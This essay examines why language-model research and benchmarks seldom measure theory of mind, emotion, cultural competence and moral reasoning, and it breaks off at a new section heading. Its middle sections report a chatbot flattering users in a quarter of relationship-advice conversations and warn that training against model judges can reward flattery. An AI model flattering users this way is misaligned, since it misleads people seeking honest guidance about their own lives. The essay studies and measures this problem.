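# Why language models are rarely tested on social, emotional and moral capabilities, and what follows from it

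## The four capabilities and how models are tested on them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous quantity of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People use them to write code and summarise documents, and also to talk about their private troubles. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April of that year, roughly 6% were requests for advice on what the user should do in their own life. Of those requests, 12% were about relationships, or about 4,500 conversations after Anthropic filtered out repeat users.

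Advice of that sort draws on four abilities: theory of mind, emotion capability, cultural competence and moral reasoning. The four can be called "social capabilities" for short, though researchers categorize them differently. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, includes a single faculty of "social cognition" among its ten. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) has 14 domains and 91 subskills, and gives each of the four abilities its own entry. Both papers define their categories by a system's observable behavior. In this sense, a model has emotion capability if it deals well with feelings in what it writes, whether or not it feels anything itself.

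Theory of mind means inferring what others believe, know, want, intend or feel. Psychologists have long tested it in children, most famously with the false-belief task, in which someone moves an object behind a character's back. Theory of mind covers much more than false beliefs, and *T@MBENCH* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 2,860 questions on 31 separate abilities. In a rough paraphrase of one question, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him, yet Mike feels guilty rather than proud. The model picks the reason from four explanations, including that Mike made a bad mistake and fears discovery, and that his brother works without a day off to pay for the lessons.

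Emotion capability means recognising, understanding and responding to emotion. Older tests mostly required a label, such as "sad" for "I broke up with my girlfriend". In *EmoBench*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) thought this too easy, because a program can learn to associate loss with sadness without working out what the lost thing meant to its owner. They added questions about what to do once you understand an emotion, such as how to respond when a relative asks you for money while you are in financial trouble yourself.

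Cultural competence is the ability to adapt judgement and communication to the norms, knowledge and values of different cultures. Knowing facts about countries is only part of it. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) focuses on style, which depends on the situation, who is talking to whom, and where they come from. In a typical test question from *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), a user who mentions being from India describes a dilemma over an arranged marriage and asks, "What should I do?"

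Moral reasoning means weighing considerations of right and wrong to reach a judgement, and acting on it. Another of Jeripity Venkata's ten dilemmas, whether to report a member of one's own family, would work equally well as a moral test question. The four abilities often overlap in this way, and Fang and colleagues say that their domains do too.

### A message to a mother

Suppose a user writes that her mother has not replied since their argument, and asks what message to send.

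The first difficulty is interpreting the mother's silence. She may be furious, or hurt and waiting for an apology. She may also wrongly believe that her daughter wants to be left alone, in which case two friendly lines would put things right. Each possibility calls for a different message, and choosing among them requires theory of mind. Separating what the user knows from what she assumes also requires it, since the model has only her side of the story. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes agreed outright that the absent person was in the wrong, based only on the user's account.

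The user also doesn't say how she feels. She could be anxious, guilty, still angry, or all of these at once, and a draft that suits a guilty daughter will grate on an angry one. Emotion capability covers inferring her feelings from a couple of sentences and finding words that calm both her and her mother. Sabour and colleagues sort EmoBench's questions on applying emotional understanding by three features: whether the relationship is personal or social, whether the problem is one's own or involves others, and whether the answer is something to do or something to say. The message to the mother involves a personal relationship, a problem with someone else, and something to say. Of EmoBench's 400 questions, 25 have this combination.

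Much of what makes a message good here depends on culture. Culture can determine who should write first, and whether a daughter may apologise to her mother by text or should visit or ask an aunt to step in. Some families would take a frank "I felt hurt when you said that" as honest, and others as insolent. *CCD-Bench* (2025), a test of choices between conflicting cultural values, uses a family dispute as an example and says guidance should be "good for their values", meaning the user's. Jeripity Venkata put ten family, work and health dilemmas to three models on behalf of users from ten countries and found the advice more individualist than local survey answers, by an average of 0.76 points on a five-point scale. Guessing a user's culture is also risky, since all three models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than Japanese people report being. The daughter in the example has not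 said where she is from, so a careful reply would either ask her or offer something that doesn't depend on the answer.

The moral questions in the daughter's case are easy to miss because nobody has raised them. They include whether she owes an apology, whether she should say things she does not mean to get her mother back, and whether she should send anything at all if her mother has asked for distance or has been violent. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) breaks the skill of handling such questions into five parts: spotting the morally relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a judgement, and noticing when information is missing. It criticises earlier tests for using scenarios in which the moral features are already highlighted. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) treats spotting those features as the foundation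 of everything else. Noticing missing information also matters here, because the daughter has left out what the argument was about.

A sensible reply might therefore ask about the argument and meanwhile offer a short draft that reopens contact without assigning blame.

Mathematics and coding tests measure very little of this. A school word problem contains every fact needed to solve it and has one right answer. The daughter's request is missing the facts that matter most, several replies would be acceptable, and the person who could say which one works is not in the conversation. A model can get every sum right without writing a sentence about another person's state of mind, and coding tests don't take marks off for siding with the user. The models best at mathematics may also be the best with people, but finding out requires a test of how models deal with people.

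### From an ability to a number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and describes a benchmark as having four parts: a phenomenon, which is the abstract thing being measured; a task that stands in for it; a metric that turns answers into a number; and a claim based on that number. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the right one.

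Social tests have the same structure, but getting from the scores to the claim requires a larger inference. Chen and colleagues measured theory of mind by the percentage of multiple-choice questions about short stories that were answered correctly. In 2024 the best model they tried, a version of GPT-4, scored 75.3% across the eight types of task, compared with 85.4% for a group of 20 graduate students. They claimed that language models had not yet reached a human-level theory of mind. The scores are reliable enough, but the claim also assumes that choosing the right answers about characters in short stories is a fair sample of understanding people.

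Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the thing the test is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly, and they check a test's validity in several ways.

- **Content validity** asks whether the test covers all the important parts of the ability. A test of emotion capability that only asks for labels fails, since it never reaches the question of what to say to an upset person.
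- **Convergent validity** asks whether the test agrees with other tests of the same ability. If two theory-of-mind benchmarks rank the same models in opposite orders, at least one of them is measuring something else.
- **Predictive validity** asks whether the score forecasts later performance, ideally outside the test. For the daughter, this is the part that counts: do models with high scores in fact write better messages?

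Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers from 2018 to 2024 that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered evidence of construct validity. About a third compared their results with another benchmark that measured something similar, and 31.2% with a more realistic setting. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Test results may also fail to predict how a model behaves elsewhere. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to apply psychological testing to language models, reports studies in which the values a model picked in forced-choice tests did not match those it expressed in conversation.

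The name of a moral test can mislead readers about what it measures. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) separates moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons. A model could imitate the form of moral reasoning without a stable basis for its answers, so a test that checks only verdicts cannot distinguish performance from competence.

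### Who decides what counts as right

Most benchmarks score models against an answer key, a set of answers fixed in advance as correct. In the same review of 445 benchmarks, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching. Exact matching is cheap and gives the same result every time. Chen and colleagues chose multiple choice so they wouldn't have to pay experts to mark open answers or worry about whether the experts agreed.

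But someone has to write the answer key, and for social questions that takes judgement. Chen and colleagues wrote their own questions, then had a second team member answer them. Where the two disagreed, they discussed and revised, bringing in a third person if necessary. They report 99.4% agreement at the end, which is high partly because the process was meant to produce agreement. For their questions on what to say or do, Sabour and colleagues had four team members each divide four quarter-points among the options according to preference. They averaged the results, and the top option became the correct answer. Agreement was strong (0.852 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the team concluded that most of the questions had an objectively correct answer. That conclusion seems too quick to me for a question about handling a quarrel, because agreement among four colleagues shows only that they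 share a view.

Human raters can score an open-ended reply, such as a draft message, against written criteria. Ye and colleagues cite a study in which psychologists judged whether models responded appropriately to descriptions of emotional situations. This method is closer to the real task, but it is slow and expensive, and raters disagree. Only 13.0% of the reviewed benchmarks used human ratings.

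The newer option is an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. It can mark thousands of free-form answers in an afternoon, and 17.1% of the benchmarks used one. Its reliability varies. Jeripity Venkata had two models rate each of 840 pieces of advice for individualism, and their ratings correlated at 0.575. This is moderate support at best for his conclusion that both were measuring the same thing, since the two sets of ratings share only about a third of their variation. One judge's scores for autonomy, authority and family also clustered so close to neutral that he dropped them. Anthropic used a Claude model to decide whether Claude had been sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users. The company checked a small subset by hand and concedes that the grader may have misclassified some conversations.

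### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Claude was sycophantic in 9% of all the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Unlike a test score, these figures measure a propensity (what a system tends to do) rather than a capability (what it can do). A model may be able to set out the mother's point of view and still usually take the daughter's side. The definitions come from *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), which provides rubrics and test questions for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to agreeableness.

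More capability is always at least as good as less. Propensities do not work like that, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A timid system takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500. The standard model of test-taking gives the probability of success as

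P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. For a propensity, the team multiplies two such curves:

P ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only while θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If there is no upper limit (u is infinite), the formula reduces to the first one. Agreeing with the daughter fits the two-sided version, because never taking her side is cold and always taking it may make the quarrel worse.

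Models can also fail to use knowledge they have. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports that leading models reliably worked out a user's cultural background from the conversation, but didn't adapt their answers to it unless the prompt guided them to reason about it. Those models would have scored well on a quiz about cultural facts.

To count the research on these capabilities, we first need to define direct study. A paper studies a capability directly if it tests or explains the capability itself. Many papers only touch on emotion in passing, for example by noting that a customer-service bot stays polite with angry callers. Fang and colleagues used this distinction to sort 15,934 papers on language models. To count as direct study, a paper had to name the capability or make it measurable as a central object of study. It also had to support this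 with a dedicated task, benchmark, experiment, analysis of the model's workings or main conclusion. They recorded the evidence as weak if the capability was only background or a means to another end.

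## How large the gap is by different counts

Fang and colleagues published their count in July 2026. They screened 31,505 papers from 2023 to 2025 at four conferences: ACL, the main conference on language processing; AAAI, which covers all of artificial intelligence; and ICML and NeurIPS, which cover machine learning. They kept the 15,934 papers in which a language model was a central object of study and the researchers examined, explained or improved at least one capability.

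Three language models, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each read every paper with the same instructions. They assigned it to whichever of the 14 domains and 91 subskills fitted, and rated the evidence for each domain as strong (direct study) or weak. A label normally stood if two of the three models agreed on it, and a tie between strong and weak counted as weak. Where the three disagreed too much, a fourth model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original paper and their annotations and decided the labels. This happened with 8,583 papers, more than a quarter of those screened.

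| Domain | Papers that study it directly | Share of 15,934 papers | Papers with it only as background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language meaning | 3,551 | 22.3% | 2,764 |
| Reasoning | 3,388 | 21.3% | 1,126 |
| Planning and decision-making | 2,149 | 13.5% | 1,302 |
| Perception | 1,954 | 12.3% | 4,546 |
| Memory | 916 | 5.7% | 475 |
| Attention | 722 | 4.5% | 344 |
| Language in context (hints, irony, politeness) | 560 | 3.5% | 2,192 |
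| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 482 | 3.0% | 285 |
| Social reasoning and interaction | 281 | 1.8% | 80 |
| Emotion | 162 | 1.0% | 35 |
| Theory of mind | 114 | 0.7% | 25 |
| Moral reasoning | 100 | 0.6% | 34 |
| Cultural competence | 95 | 0.6% | 34 |
| Creativity | 75 | 0.5% | 14 |

There are about 30 papers on reasoning for every one on theory of mind. The four social capabilities together have 471 entries, so at most 3.0% of the papers study any of them directly, and fewer if some papers appear in two rows.

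These shares would be small even under a looser definition of direct study. Adding the papers in the last column raises emotion only to 1.2%, and the other three to between 0.8% and 0.9%. Changing the denominator makes a bit more difference, but the shares are still very small. Fang and colleagues group their 14 domains into three layers, from basic to complex, and found 3,239, 5,294 and 2,937 papers that directly study something in each. Some papers may belong to more than one layer, so these are at most 11,470 different papers, and at least 4,464 others study none of the domains directly. Excluding those others raises emotion to at least 1.4% and theory of mind to at least 1.0%.

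### What the papers cover within each domain

All 100 papers on moral reasoning deal with moral judgement, in which a model judges whether a situation or an action is right or wrong. Only 20 look at whether a model's conduct matches the principles it states. Only 11, over three years, look at whether a model carries out a moral decision despite risk or opposition, which matters a good deal once models act on people's behalf.

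The figure of 20 is probably too low. Fang and colleagues define that subskill to include holding to one's principles under hostile prompts or pressure to produce harmful content. Researchers who work on jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) study this all the time, but they usually call it safety research, and the annotating models seem to have left most of it out of the moral category.

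Of the 162 papers on emotion, 161 cover recognising it, 105 understanding its causes, and 27 using it to help with thinking or solving problems. The scheme's other two emotion subskills, regulating emotions and accepting them, rank below these three, so each has at most 27 papers. The definition of the domain mentions responding to emotion, but none of the five subskills is consoling another person, so we cannot tell from these counts how many papers study what a model should write to someone who is upset.

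All 95 papers on culture involve cultural knowledge, while 60 involve adapting a service or procedure to a person's culture and 59 involve adjusting how one communicates. Theory of mind has the most even spread of the four areas. Of its 114 papers, 94 cover taking another's perspective, 92 cover intentions and 75 cover beliefs.

This narrowness is common outside the social domains too. Selective attention appears in 99.3% of the papers on attention, and the leading subskill has a median share of 97.9% across all 14 domains. Some of the narrowness comes from how the categories are defined. It would be hard to write about moral reasoning without touching on moral judgement, for example, so the low figures are more informative than the high ones.

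### Which topics researchers study together

Fang and colleagues also checked whether the same papers cover several domains. They used a measure called lift, which compares the number of joint papers with the number to expect if the two topics had nothing to do with each other:

lift = (n_AB / N) ÷ ((n_A / N) × (n_B / N))

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of papers that directly study each topic, n_AB is the number that study both, and N is 15,934. Theory of mind has 114 papers and social reasoning has 281. If the topics were unrelated, we would expect 114 × 281 / 15,934, or about 2, papers to study both. There are 62, so the lift is 30.84, the highest of any pair of topics with at least 20 shared papers.

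That number overstates how closely the two topics are linked, because lift can go far higher for rare topics than for common ones. If every theory-of-mind paper also studied social reasoning, the lift would be 56.7. For language meaning and reasoning, the two largest domains, complete overlap would give only 4.5, and the actual figure is 2.47. Both pairs reach a little over half their maximum, so the social topics are no more closely linked than the two largest domains. Social reasoning appears in 54% of theory-of-mind papers, and language meaning appears in 55% of reasoning papers.

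The definitions also overlap. Fang and colleagues' subskills for social reasoning include inferring another person's perspective and reasoning about what one person thinks another believes, which most textbooks would also count as theory of mind. A paper on either subskill would almost certainly get both the social reasoning and theory of mind labels.

Social reasoning also shares 22 papers with cultural competence and 22 with moral reasoning, in each case about 12 or 13 times as many as expected by chance. Few papers study any two of the four social capabilities together, although helping the daughter with a message to her mother requires all four at once. Fang and colleagues list the five pairs with the highest lift among those with at least 20 joint papers, and the lowest lift on the list is 11.98. Any two of the four capabilities with 20 joint papers would have a lift above 17 and so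 would be on the list, but no such pair is. Therefore, in three years of research at these conferences, fewer than 20 papers directly studied both theory of mind and emotion, and the same is true of every other pair of the four.

### How far to trust the count

The experts' check on the annotating models was limited. Two cognitive scientists reviewed 50 of the 31,505 screened papers and agreed with each other fairly well on the domains, with a kappa of 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Fang and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed with the models, which is the figure needed to judge the models' annotations.

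The 50 papers also probably included few on these subjects. A simple random sample of that size would contain, on average, less than one paper on any of the four capabilities. The team describes its sample as stratified, meaning that they drew set numbers from different groups of papers, and it included both papers they had kept and papers they had rejected. Unless they also chose papers by domain, which they do not report doing, the check provides almost no evidence about the labels for emotion, theory of mind, culture and morality.

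Rare categories are also sensitive to small errors. If the models had wrongly put 0.3% of all the papers under moral reasoning, that would account for 48 of the 100 papers in that category. The order of the bottom rows is therefore not meaningful, and any of these shares could be off by half. The gap between reasoning and theory of mind is much more reliable, because the models would have to have missed 29 out of every 30 theory of mind papers for the two categories to be the same size.

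The choice of conferences is a more serious worry. Only 2,920 of the 15,934 papers came from ACL, and the rest came from conferences on machine learning or AI in general. The sample leaves out EMNLP and NAACL, two other large language-processing conferences, and ICLR, a machine-learning conference. If EMNLP and NAACL resemble ACL, adding them could not raise the share of theory-of-mind papers above 3.9% or the share of emotion papers above 5.5%, and would probably leave both well below. Those would be the shares of ACL's language-model papers if all 114 theory-of-mind papers and all the emotion papers in the sample had appeared there.

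The count also leaves out human-computer interaction and psychology, for which no such limit exists. Researchers who study how people confide in chatbots have their own conferences, and psychologists publish mainly in journals. Someone looking for research on emotional support from chatbots would start there, not at ICML. The count therefore measures the attention of the people who mostly build and test models, and Fang and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the conferences and years they chose. The count also stops at the end of 2025, so it includes none of the moral and cultural tests published in 2026, and it excludes tests that companies run in private.

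A share of 0.6% is small, but it amounts to 100 papers, or about 33 a year. That could be enough to answer many questions if the papers are good and build on one another. Research on language models has also grown so fast that a topic can gain papers every year and still lose share. Fang and colleagues do not break their results down by year, so we cannot tell from their count whether the social topics are falling behind or catching up.

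### Counts of benchmarks

Bean and colleagues counted only benchmarks. They searched 46,114 conference articles from 2018 to 2024 for the word "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", and two rounds of filtering left 445. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of these (about 82 benchmarks), alignment of 8.1% (about 36) and code generation of 5.7% (about 25). Alignment, which means getting models to behave as people intend, comes closest to the social capabilities, but it is a poor stand-in for them because a model can refuse to help build a bomb without being able to recognize how a user feels.

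The figure for reasoning is close to Fang and colleagues' 21.3%. The two counts are not independent, since both include ACL, ICML and NeurIPS papers from 2023 and 2024. But Bean and colleagues also include EMNLP, NAACL and ICLR, so reasoning remains prominent when those conferences are counted.

The reviewers' method could have missed some social tests. Its first step excluded any paper whose title and abstract never used the word "benchmark", and psychologists tend to write about "scales" and "tasks" instead. The reviewers also excluded any test that needed audio or video. This probably removed more tests of emotion than of mathematics, because people express much of their emotion through the voice and face.

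Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) selected 283 benchmarks that they considered representative for *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*. They sorted these into general capabilities (language, knowledge and reasoning), specialist domains such as law, finance and engineering, and particular targets such as safety and the performance of AI agents, but had no category for dealing with people.

The social tests are in two categories. Five are under psychology, between education and finance. Three of them test psychological knowledge or counselling in Chinese, and the other two give models personality scales and similar questionnaires. The rest are among the 19 benchmarks in the final category, "Others". They include CDEval and NormAd-ETI, on cultural values and norms, EmotionQueen, on emotional intelligence, and PET-Bench, on virtual pets that offer emotional support. The category also includes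 tests of online shopping, music and computer chip design.

Five psychology tests and these four make nine out of 283, or roughly 3%. The share could be higher, because some of the benchmarks for AI agents involve games of deception and negotiation, or lower, because an exam on psychological theory does not test social capability. It also depends on which benchmarks Ni and colleagues thought representative. Even so, no reasonable sorting of their list seems likely to bring the social share near that of reasoning. They do see a trend towards "human-centered" evaluation, and several of the tests in "Others" fit that description.

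### Finding missing concepts inside a model

Counting tests by title or category doesn't show what each test leaves out. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025, accepted for ICML 2026) examines what happens inside a model while it reads the test questions.

As a language model processes each word, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Researchers train a second, smaller program, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert this list into a much longer one in which only a few entries are active at a time. Each entry tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as football or a polite refusal, and a language model writes a label for it. Bohacek and colleagues treat the entries as a dictionary of concepts. Their main results use a dictionary of more than 45,000 entries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

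1. The model reads every question in a benchmark. For each question i and concept c, the researchers add up how strongly the concept responds to each word or part of a word, and divide by the length of the question. The result is a score, s(c,i), which does not favour long questions.
2. They add up the scores for a concept over the whole benchmark and divide by the average total for all concepts. A result of 1 means that the benchmark covers this concept as much as it covers the average one.
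3. They average the coverage over all the benchmarks, giving each equal weight whatever its size. If the result is almost zero, the concept is missing. Of the remaining concepts, the bottom tenth are underrepresented and the top tenth overrepresented.
4. To find the model's own weak points, they take its marks m(i) on the questions and weight them by how much each question involves the concept: performance = Σ m(i) × s(c,i) ÷ Σ s(c,i).

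Suppose a concept such as apology scores 0.3 on a question the model gets right and 0.1 on one it gets wrong. The model's performance on apology is then 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75.

Bohacek and colleagues measured how much coverage different concepts received in ten well-known benchmarks of mathematics, factual accuracy, reasoning and social bias, including Social IQA, which tests common sense about social situations. Most concepts had little coverage, and a few had a great deal. Discussion of English Premier League football, especially the Manchester clubs, was among the ten best-covered concepts.

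They found 314 concepts, about 1%, missing from all ten benchmarks. Two examples are an assistant explaining why it needs more information and an assistant explaining its limitations. A careful reply to the daughter would include the first, because she hasn't said what the argument was about. Keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for role-play was among the ten concepts with the lowest coverage. Social IQA had gaps in its own subject. It lacked "Instructions about how someone should behave or what qualities to embody" and the idea of a speaker defending a plan that others did not expect.

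The model did worst on similar concepts, including politely declining inappropriate requests and keeping professional boundaries while still helping. Expressing a commitment to help was among the concepts it did best on. The researchers suspect that gaps in benchmarks and gaps in model performance reinforce each other, since developers have little reason to fix a weakness that no benchmark exposes.

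These results don't measure the size of the social gap, because Bohacek and colleagues don't report what share of the missing concepts are social. The concepts they name mostly concern an assistant's manners and limits, and none is about working out what another person believes or feels. Some may be missing because the formula runs over the text of the questions. An explanation of why more information is necessary would normally come in the answer, and exam questions rarely contain an assistant.

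The method can also find only concepts that the model already has, a limit that matters particularly for culture. If a small model never learned who ought to apologise first in a Korean family, for example, the dictionary has no entry for it, and the method can't detect that it's missing. Within those limits, the coverage scores are stable. They barely moved when Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping a random fifth of the questions each time. A different model's dictionary produced similar themes, though the concepts didn't match one for one.

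### How often people bring personal matters to chatbots

Whether 1% of papers is too few depends on what the share ought to be. An obvious yardstick is how people use the models.

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT gives the lowest figure for personal use. The United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, reports that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages and games and role-play 0.4%, compared with 4.2% for programming. OpenAI's researchers called the personal share "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is about 48 million. If the share of research should match the share of messages, there is little or no shortage, because up to 3.0% of Fang and colleagues' papers study one of the four capabilities.

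This comparison sorts messages by topic, which doesn't show what capabilities they require. Writing accounted for 24% of messages in the same study, and about two-thirds of writing requests were for changes to a text the user had supplied. Many of those texts must have been awkward emails to a boss or a former partner, and improving them takes a sense of how the reader will react. The more recent figures from OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which run to September 2026, have a similar problem. OpenAI sorts messages into asking, doing and expressing, and expressing covers only messages in which the user shares views or feelings without wanting information or action. The daughter's request for a draft would count as doing, and a question about whether she had been unfair would count as asking.

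Anthropic counts conversations instead of messages. *Claude for Affective Use*, a summary of its June 2025 study, reports that 2.9% of Claude chats were "affective", meaning that people sought interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic role-play out of an emotional or psychological need. The 2026 figure of about 6% is for personal guidance, which is a different category, so it does not mean that affective use has doubled. Anthropic reports that 26% of the guidance conversations were about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about money. The relationship conversations were therefore about 0.7% of all the conversations in the sample.

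Counting conversations also understates personal use. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) finds that conversations about relationships, health and personal reflection tend to run longer than those for translation or image generation.

Several sources suggest that personal use is growing, though each measures something different. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports OpenAI data in which the work-related share of consumer messages fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, but it counts everything outside work as personal, including recipes. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) shows that the share of discussion on r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum, about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. This measures what people discuss, and they may discuss emotional support more readily than routine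 tasks. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) measures behaviour more directly, by tracking how many participants ever treated ChatGPT as a companion and how many turns each of them spent doing so. Most used it as an adviser or assistant, but companionship was increasing. Only 13.7% of that companionship took place through interfaces other than voice, so text-only benchmarks would miss much of it.

Shares of people can look completely different from shares of messages. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with homework fifty times and about a friend once has sought personal advice, yet that is only one conversation in 51. Take Anthropic's data, in which about 5.9% of conversations sought guidance. If every user had that same chance of asking for guidance in each conversation, the proportion who had done so at least once after 12 conversations would be

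1 − (1 − 0.059)¹² ≈ 0.52

or about half. Real users differ from one another, so the true proportion is probably lower. The more that personal conversations cluster among certain people, the fewer people have them at all.

Conversations about mental health and relationships cluster among people for whom a bad answer could matter most. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) compares users by their scores on a standard depression questionnaire. Those who scored 10 or more out of 27, a common threshold for moderate depression, brought more of these problems to ChatGPT, and did so more at night and in recurring patterns. ChatGPT's replies in these conversations were more supportive in form, but the researchers found no robust increase in how often it pointed people towards professional help.

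For this reason, the volume of messages seems a poor guide to how much research there should be. Few people would set the budget for testing a car's airbags by the share of journeys that end in a crash. The share of people who use chatbots in this way is no better a guide, since a paper on reasoning may help with every kind of use, including advice, while a paper on cultural norms helps with fewer. Fang and colleagues want developers to choose coverage that suits a system's purpose, and do not argue for covering their 14 domains equally. By that standard, a chatbot that millions of people consult about their families needs good tests of its advice. Whether it has them depends more on the quality of a few dozen benchmarks than on their share of the total.

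## Why these capabilities are studied less

Four explanations come up repeatedly. Social questions lack agreed answers, so they are hard to score. Work on capabilities that already have benchmarks attracts more reputation and money. Experts on social life publish in other fields. Finally, human judges are expensive. The four are compatible, but some have much better evidence than others.

### Answers that a program can check

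Most benchmarks need an answer key that nobody disputes. In the review by Bean and colleagues, exact matching was by far the most common scoring method, and 40.7% of the benchmarks used no other. Only 1.8% relied on human ratings alone.

People also disagree about what many of the tested abilities are, though this seems to matter less. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. (The tallies in their appendix, 225 contested and 203 agreed, would put the share slightly above half.) Researchers regularly test contested concepts. Alignment benchmarks often target ideas as disputed as "harmlessness", and philosophers have argued for centuries about reasoning, the most popular subject of all. A benchmark needs agreement on individual answers. People who disagree about what reasoning is still accept that a train covering 120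 km in two hours averages 60 km/h, but there is no such agreement on what the daughter should write to her mother.

Mathematics also has a supply of ready-made questions. Of the reviewed benchmarks, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources. There is no similar supply of exam questions about personal situations, such as what to text your mother after a quarrel.

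Answer keys have become more valuable because developers now train models on them as well. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. One common method compares the attempts with each other:

A = (r − m) ÷ s

Here r is the mark for one attempt (1 if right, 0 if wrong), m is the average mark for the group of attempts, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the marks vary. Suppose the model tries to solve an equation eight times and gets it right twice. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training pushes the model towards the right attempts and away from the wrong ones, in proportion to A. The same method works for code, because a computer can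 check whether the program passes its tests.

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't mark a response to a family quarrel in the same way. Developers can use an LLM judge instead, but training then rewards whatever the judge scores highly, which may include flattery. Developers can therefore use a large set of mathematics problems for both testing and training, but a good set of family quarrels mainly for testing.

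*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), the launch essay for a new research organisation, describes a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable and open-ended tasks. It points out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, and that AI has improved rapidly on those. In Kapoor and colleagues' first open-ended trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. So the preference for checkable tasks affects the study of one of the field's most closely watched questions, as well as the study of social skills. The essay does not measure how much of the gap comes from training on checkable answers.

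The best measurement of what researchers choose to test comes from Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They used a language model to match a sample of tasks from 43 AI agent benchmarks (72,342 tasks in total) to a US government database of occupations and work activities. Two human annotators checked 90 of the matches, with agreement of around 90%.

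The tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. The team estimates that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, yet these fields get only 1.4% and 0.3% of the examples. Among skills, much of the testing covers two activities, "getting information" and "working with computers". "Interacting with others", one of the database's four broad categories of activity, gets very little, although nearly every job involves it. Only two of the 43 benchmarks are classed as social. Agents did worse at coordinating with others than at self-contained work, so the shortage of social tests is not explained by agents having already mastered the skill.

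Wang and colleagues conclude that convenience drives the choice of tasks more than employment or economic value does, and that researchers favour work with clear instructions and easily verified results. The figures fit this, but the team did not rate how checkable each field is, so this cause is inferred. Familiarity would produce much the same pattern, because the people who build benchmarks are mostly programmers, who can write a programming task without hiring anyone. The checkability explanation fits architecture and engineering poorly. These fields get 0.7% of the examples, although a lot of their work ends in a calculation that a program could verify, and 71% of their work is digital.

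### An easy test that few people study

Theory of mind is an even harder case. In a classic false-belief question, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and her brother moves them to a shelf. Where will Anna look first? The answer is the drawer, and exact matching can score it. A short program could write thousands of such stories with different people, objects and rooms, each with its answer attached, and they would also suit reinforcement learning.

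Theory-of-mind tests are easy to score, but that has not been enough to attract many researchers. Fang and colleagues found only 75 theory-of-mind papers that dealt with beliefs of any kind. Theory of mind as a whole had only slightly more papers than moral reasoning, where people often disagree about the answers.

When models outgrew grade-school mathematics tests, researchers wrote many harder ones, so the fact that false-belief questions became too easy for models is not enough to explain why they receive little attention. These questions cover only a small part of theory of mind, and the rest is as hard to score as other social capabilities. That difficulty doesn't explain why so few people have studied the part that is easy to score.

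Ease of scoring better explains which part of a subject gets studied. Papers on emotion nearly always cover recognising it, which a test can score with a label, and papers on moral reasoning cover judgements far more often than conduct. The way Fang and colleagues drew their categories may explain some of this focus on tasks with short answers, but we would also expect it if researchers choose a social topic for other reasons and then look for the part they can score.

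### Reputation and money

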